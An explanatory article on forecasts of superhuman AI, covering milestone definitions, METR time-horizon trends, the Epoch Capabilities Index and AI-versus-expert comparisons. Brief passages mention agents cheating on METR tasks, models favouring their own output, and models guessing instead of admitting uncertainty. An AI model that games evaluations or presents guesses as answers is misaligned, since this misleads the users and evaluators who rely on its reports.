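# Timelines to superhuman AI: whether it could arrive within a few years, and whether there would be warning

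## What is being forecast, and what "without warning" can mean

An "AI timeline" is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Until a few years ago, most of these forecasts pointed to the middle of the century. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now thought AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The six work with the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The biggest influence on their new forecasts was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, on how much faster the AI company Anthropic was making progress.

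Others read the same report but did not go that far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thought people were changing their minds too quickly.

### The word "godlike"

Popular accounts often call such systems "godlike". Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, popularized the word in an essay in the *Financial Times* (April 2023) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Hogarth wrote that "a three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity" of AGI, so he called it "God-like AI", meaning a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He meant the word as a warning.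 According to Longreads' summary, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he asked companies to cooperate instead of racing, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

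"Godlike" has no technical definition, and there is no test for it that a system could pass or fail, so nobody can forecast when AI will become godlike. Forecasters do try to date the nearest equivalent, superintelligence, but they disagree about what counts as superintelligence.

### Some machine-learning terms

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. In training, a computer adjusts those numbers little by little until the model gets good at predicting its examples, which are mostly text. Training takes a great deal of computing power, called "compute" and measured in arithmetic operations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ operations and that of its successor, GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as many. Companies also need compute to run finished models and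 to run the experiments researchers use to decide which changes are worth making. Even a company with a million AIs doing research would have to wait to run experiments if it had too few chips.

After learning from examples, most current models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests. An agent is a model that developers connect to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and leave to work through a task in many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

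### The milestones

AGI is a poor target for a forecast because its definition is imprecise. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but acknowledges that this leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most". Language models drafted the report and the researchers checked it. The AI Futures Project keeps "AGI" as a loose label and forecasts narrower milestones instead. In the table below, the wording for the Automated Coder follows *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the tests in the right-hand column come from *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025). The tests are thought experiments about putting the future system into a present-day company.

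| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. | On 5% of the company's compute, it is as productive as all the human coders would be without AI. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. | On 1% of the compute, it matches a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best person there. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder. |
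| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | It is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. |
| Superintelligence | It is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. | It could do those same jobs, and its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. |
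| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation, manual ones included, better and more cheaply than people. | None. This is a term from surveys. |

The SAR test depends on research taste, which is AI researchers' term for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Under the superintelligence test, if the median professional scored 100 on some made-up scale and the best human 150, a superintelligence would have to score 250. To pass the TED-AI test, a system need only be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI compute. TED-AI could therefore exist while the world still had far too few chips for it to replace most office workers.

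The order of the table partly reflects a theory of how AI will progress. Mowshowitz expects TED-AI or superintelligence to follow a SAR quickly, because the SAR's owner would use it to build better AI. This is Good's loop, now usually called recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli replies that people with long timelines dispute this link. Progress outside AI research may depend on things that AI research can't supply, such as data from other fields, and METR's report covers only the automation of AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise distinguishes the belief that AI will soon automate AI research from the belief that superintelligence then follows. He took the report as strong evidence about the first and moderate evidence about the second.

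*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) adds a third claim that people tend to bundle with these two, that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived. Someone can accept that self-improvement is imminent and still reject the other claims.

The meanings of these terms also change over time. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* originally defined a SAR as an AI that equals the top human researcher in the field, works faster, and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies. Specifically, it had to match what the company's best researchers could do if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. By December 2025 the AI 2027 team had dropped both multipliers. The SAR that its members now expect in 2027 is therefore much weaker than the one in their original scenario, which matters when comparing the dates.

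People use "superintelligence" even more loosely. In November 2026 Mowshowitz used the word for both SAR and TED-AI, and Tadepalli summed up the AI Futures forecast as superintelligence in 2027, although the group's own definition sets a higher bar. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published that month by the news site Defense One, ran under a headline about experts who expect "superintelligent AI" as soon as the following year. Readers who take that to mean the fourth row of the table will come away with a bolder claim than the AI Futures Project made.

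Another term used in surveys is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation also requires economic deployment. That explanation is doubtful, because the survey's definition is about occupations becoming "fully automatable", which depends on what machines could do. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

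As a result, two people who agree about the future can seem to disagree. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect an Automated Coder in 2027, a SAR in 2028, TED-AI in 2031 and a visible effect on employment in 2040. When a journalist asks each when "advanced AI" will arrive, Anna, a programmer, says 2027 and Ben, a labour economist, says 2040.

Sarma and colleagues describe the same thing among real forecasters. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI could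 be much shorter, but nobody knows by how much. Mowshowitz's list of things a timeline can measure includes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could come before most people notice anything.

### Dates as probabilities

A forecaster who names a year is summarising a probability distribution, which gives each possible year a chance. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives some milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over all later years and "never". The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median, the point by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030, because the chances add up to 43% by the end of 2029 and 52% by the end of 2030. This forecaster can truthfully say "2027 is the most likely year", "even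 odds by 2030" and "four to one against 2027".

The mode and median of a forecast differ because a milestone cannot arrive earlier than today, but there is no limit to how late it can arrive. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

The best-known forecast in this field suffered from this confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues set their scenario in 2027 because that was their most likely year, although their medians were later. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's own median had slipped to 2028. One co-author explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the earlier year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, "and because it would be annoying to change". In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its prediction. AI Futures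 Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) responds to those articles, mainly objecting that reporters had compared an old mode with new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the comparison exaggerated the delay.

The November 2026 claim is stronger than the one in the scenario's title. The six forecasters now consider it more likely than not that a SAR arrives by the end of 2027. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause that delayed a SAR to 2035 would not prove them wrong.

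### Four meanings of "without warning"

People who fear, or dismiss, an arrival "without warning" can have quite different events in mind.

An **ability jump** happens when one model cannot do something and the next one can, with no measurable sign in between that the change was coming. The AI Futures Project allows for a version of this in its account of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. If AI will one day outperform people at coding tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite, and the group accepts that this could happen through an abrupt shift instead of a smooth curve. A very steep curve could feel the same from outside. In the group's simulations, the passage from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and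 sometimes the feedback loop of AI improving AI fizzles out until more compute is available. A rise lasting a few months would be visible on a monthly chart but would be over before a legislature had passed a bill.

**Ability rises steadily, but tests miss it.** Steady progress would give warning if tests could measure it. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that METR might more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost exponentially more to build and to time with human experts. Observers might then be unable to tell steady exponential growth from much faster growth in the year when the difference mattered most. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that the broad, real-world abilities of greatest concern may be hard to verify in a laboratory at all.

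**Only the developer knows.** A new capability will probably appear first in a model that its developer has not released, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the developer may keep it internal for some time for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. The staff would have ample warning, but governments and everyone else would learn of the capability only when the company told them or someone leaked it. Forecasters already work with unequal information. In the same December 2025 post, Kokotajlo mentioned private information that inclined him towards shorter timelines, but did not disclose it.

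**The signs are public, but people disagree about what they mean.** Lifland and colleagues took METR's report as grounds to expect a SAR within about a year. Tadepalli suspected that Anthropic had been giving its researchers more compute for experiments, which would mean that AI accounted for less of the acceleration. Mowshowitz complained that the report was hardly news, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months and many people believed it only when METR confirmed it. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

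Neither better tests nor more disclosure would do much about this last kind of surprise. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers settle in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. Two of their examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI carrying out more than half of AI research.

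## Trends in test scores: task length and combined indexes

One sign that Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for is AI completing several-week software projects on its own, which is close to what METR's time horizons measure. METR's chart of those horizons is probably the most cited evidence for short timelines. It uses a unit that everyone understands, and its trend line is easy to extend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

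METR measures the length of a task by timing people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person does not distort much. When METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. Nearly all the tasks come from the same three fields, and a computer can score each one.

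METR then connects a model to suitable tools and runs it six times on every task. Staff check the runs for cheating and correct the scores. For each model they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 2^(−1.39/β).

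Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success (β = 0.69). Its odds are 1 to 1 on an eight-hour task, 2 to 1 on a four-hour task and 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a two-hour task, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

To get a trend, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

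log₂ h = a + b × release date

The slope b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b years. A slope of 1.7 means one doubling about every seven months.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

### How fast horizons have grown

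Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They added that growth might have sped up in 2024. They calculated that if the trend held and carried over to real software work, within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, or about seven months. It was 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

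METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks than the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

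The doubling times of 7 months, 131 days (4.3 months) and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so the decline from one to the next doesn't by itself show a steady acceleration. The January results allow a cleaner comparison, which does show faster growth in recent years. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024, so on its own it is no evidence that growth sped up again during 2026.

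Estimates from short periods are also unstable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025 up to August. Greenblatt had thought a big expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR was using then.

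The table gives METR's estimates for some well-known models. The first five rows are from the January release, and the last is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
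| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress at the recent pace. The best models now pass most of the tasks, so METR has few tasks left that can tell them apart. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Even so, the result was ahead of expectations. In January 2026 Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a working week.

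Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the January task set. Small choices in the analysis also affect the results more than they used to. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for older ones.

### Extending the line

The longest horizon that METR trusted on the January tasks is 16 hours, so it is a convenient starting point for extrapolation. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, which is about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). A model with a horizon of one working year would therefore follow the first 16-hour model by about 25 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or by 49 months if it doubles every seven months.

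Starting instead from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 gives these dates:

| Horizon | Doublings still needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

At the end of 2027, the faster line reaches about 500 hours, or three months of work, and the slower one reaches about 150 hours. Neither trend alone reaches a one-year horizon that year. People who expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 must therefore think that a horizon of a few months is enough, expect growth to speed up, or rely on other evidence, as Lifland and colleagues did with METR's report on Anthropic.

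These dates depend on METR's human times, which METR treats as exact, although some are guesses, others are based on a few people, and none account for the people who failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version.

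If METR's human times are all too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, which shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A shift of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the dates in the table by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower. That is too small to affect whether AI will have a one-year horizon in 2028 or 2038.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this. If it did, an ordinary expert would need longer on the long tasks than METR's figures suggest, and true horizons would be growing faster than the measured ones. The effect is probably modest. Going from GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon to a 40-hour horizon takes 9.4 doublings. If the 40-hour tasks took an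 ordinary expert 60 hours, and METR's times for the short tasks were right, the same progress would be 10 doublings, and the doubling time would be only about 6% shorter.

The doubling time is robust to mistakes about how long people take, but less so to which tasks METR includes. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old task set and 131 on the January one. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the mix of difficulty probably differs somewhat between the two sets.

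### Whether the curve is exponential

All of these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. METR defends that assumption with data up to March 2025, which an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one (a hyperbolic curve rises to infinity at a particular date). It also rejects a logistic trend, which would level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. However, it is very hard to predict where a logistic curve will level off using data from its early part.

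But according to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable curves fit the later results, from January, about equally well and give very different forecasts.

A small difference in assumptions can produce such a disagreement. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 19 months, instead of 25 at a constant pace. If each takes 10% more time, seven take 34 months. After two doublings, these paths are still less than a month apart, too close to tell apart on METR's chart. But if doublings keep getting 10% shorter, their times add up to 36 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite.

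A shrinking doubling time would make sense if long tasks eventually stop being harder in any new way. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, but going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require quite different skills. AI that speeds up AI research would also shorten the doublings. However, progress could slow because companies may have gained a lot from expanding reinforcement learning while it was cheap, and they can't multiply spending on it by ten every year.

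METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

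The acceleration doesn't seem to be an illusion produced by models crossing an easy stretch, because progress was faster on the harder part that followed. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, horizons went from 3.5 minutes to an hour in 23 months, mostly across the easy stretch, and doubled about every 5.6 months. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, on the harder part, they doubled about every 3.7 months. These comparisons are between single models with wide error bars, but if anything, Nguyen and Fithian's correction makes recent progress look faster.

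A more radical objection is that no measure of AI ability has a true unit, one that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues this and concludes that "exponential" describes the measure more than the ability behind it. The objection is right within limits. It counts against anyone who infers an intelligence explosion or a plateau directly from a chart. It matters less for the narrower question of when AI will be able to do a three-month programming task, because the length of that task is already measured in human time.

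### What horizon a superhuman worker would need

Nobody knows what horizon would let an AI replace a researcher, but a finite one might be enough. METR treats work as a single task only if people cannot easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. If most of a researcher's work in a year can be split into pieces that take a week or less, an AI with a horizon of a few weeks could do most of it. Someone or something would still need to choose the pieces and put them together.

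The need for reliability points in the opposite direction. Most employers would not keep a worker who failed half of all week-long assignments. If a project has 50 steps that must all succeed, and mistakes can't be fixed, a 99% success rate at each step gives only a 61% chance of finishing, and a 50% rate gives practically none.

Retrying helps when a computer can check the result, but less than it would if attempts at the same task were independent. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed at least once 97% of the time. In METR's runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with perfect checking and a great many retries, it would probably complete only about two thirds of them.

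METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the others, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. These similar rates are weaker evidence than they seem because, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January, a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom separately. A model's estimated 80% horizon can even fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, because the curve becomes flatter. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* goes further, calling the 80% horizons "an order of magnitude off" in its title.

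People also fail long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human participants. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. It would reach human level around 2026 or 2027, though this date is very uncertain.

The faster growth comes partly from defining the horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human curve. As the model's curve rises towards the human one, the crossing point moves quickly towards longer tasks. Once the model's curve is higher at every length, the two no longer cross and the horizon becomes infinite, even if the model has improved by an ordinary amount. This is a fair way to define "better than people at any length", but it depends on how often METR's contractors failed,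 a figure that METR has not emphasised.

Those contractors were also new to the code and had no colleagues to ask, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long the work takes a professional who does it every day. An eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new freelancer than by a long-standing employee. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, and METR found that models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement. Horizons have also risen exponentially in other fields, but from different starting points, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

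### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A trend in one kind of task could simply reflect what companies have been training for. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has a broader measure called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale.

Averaging the scores would not work, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. The ECI uses a statistical approach from educational testing called item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian also used. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k, and predicts the score as:

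score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

As a made-up example, a benchmark might have a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 170 should score 73% on it, and a model with an ability of 174 should score 80%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, the two models should score 98.2% and 98.8%, which is too close to tell them apart, so the index needs a supply of new, harder benchmarks. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so an ability of 174 does not mean a model is twice as able as one at 87.

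Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, announced a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months. The new record was above the trend.

The same progress can appear as a straight line on the ECI and an exponential on METR's chart. Under the ECI formula, a fixed gain in points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. If models gain 14 points in a year and their time horizon doubles 3.3 times, one doubling corresponds to about four points. Analysts use more carefully fitted conversions of this kind to estimate horizons for models that METR has not tested.

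The broader index only partly shows that progress is general. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on those fields, where answers are easy to check. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it might have missed a change. Still, the result is consistent with the worry that models have improved faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on other tasks, and a superhuman researcher would need to do both.

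Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compared horizons estimated from the ECI with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the ECI estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes.

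A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be only 18 months behind the ECI estimates. A bigger problem for these forecasts is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the trends. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and dates read off METR's chart will be far too early for real research.

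Four months is a short period, though, and the comparison has other weaknesses. Its long horizons are converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR. It also relies on the 80% level, where METR's own method is least reliable. Naam answers the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, no system could have an 80% horizon on them. These weaknesses do not fully explain a 33-fold gap, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result at Epoch AI, where the two models at the top of the ECI both fell short of the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

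## How current systems compare with human experts

Epoch AI's index ranks models against one another, so it doesn't directly show which people they can beat, or at which tasks. Finding that out requires giving an AI and a person the same kind of task and judging the results. These comparisons matter for the forecasts because TED-AI must beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so an AI that lags badly at a few kinds of work would not qualify.

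Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a lower standard, which is that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and concluded that it "almost" met this standard. "Jagged" commonly describes an AI that is far better than people at one task and worse than them at another that looks similar.

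### Mathematics

AI has its clearest lead in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations describing how fluids flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's September article *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. If all of them ran the whole time, that is equivalent to 440 years of full-time work. In November the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was also proved with the help of AI.

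A computer checked the Navier–Stokes proof. For this kind of check, a person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program verifies that every line follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but they don't have to trust the author. AI can now do this translation quickly too. Dozens of agents working under one Anthropic researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its agents had done the same in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

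Test scores are consistent with this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI.

How much of this AI did alone is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of blowup without any outside force, and it relied heavily on AI. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided Google DeepMind's agents when they proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December. AI can evidently find proofs that the best mathematicians had failed to find, but nobody has run a comparable test of whether it chooses better problems than they do.

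### Forecasting

Forecasting contests can be scored against actual events, without an expert judge. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and which no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Because luck plays a large part in a single contest, a second comparison on the same platform, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, is more informative. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie.

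In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Metaculus's head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point lead therefore means that the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22), while a 0.26-point lead means 0.3% more. The bots closed nearly all of the gap within a year but have not overtaken the professionals.

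### Driving

Driverless cars test AI in the physical world and provide the longest record of machines doing a skilled job unsupervised. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, roughly what 20,000 American drivers cover in a year, and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Although this is the company's own analysis, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who are often critical of claims about AI, also treat self-driving cars as safer than human drivers in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

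On 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most human drivers would have understood what the patrol cars were doing. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's November article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

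Both findings can be true, because crash rates average over millions of ordinary miles and closures are rare. The cars also share their software, so if one mishandles a situation, many others are likely to mishandle it too. The 82% figure compares the cars with ordinary drivers, so it doesn't show whether they drive better than the best human drivers.

### Paid work

Hong graded six models by hand on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their work would not have helped much.

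Even in programming, where models are strong, code can pass its tests and still be badly organised or hard to maintain. The coding company Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison of models. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it doesn't measure how far models are from human experts, since maintainers also reject plenty of changes written by people.

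The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result directly with the one a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Fable 5 is an older model than Fable 5.2, so the 15.8% figure may already be out of date. It is still far below the 95% of remote jobs in the test for TED-AI, even allowing for the three months of preparation the test permits.

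Clients also need to know when an expert is unsure. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. In November GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

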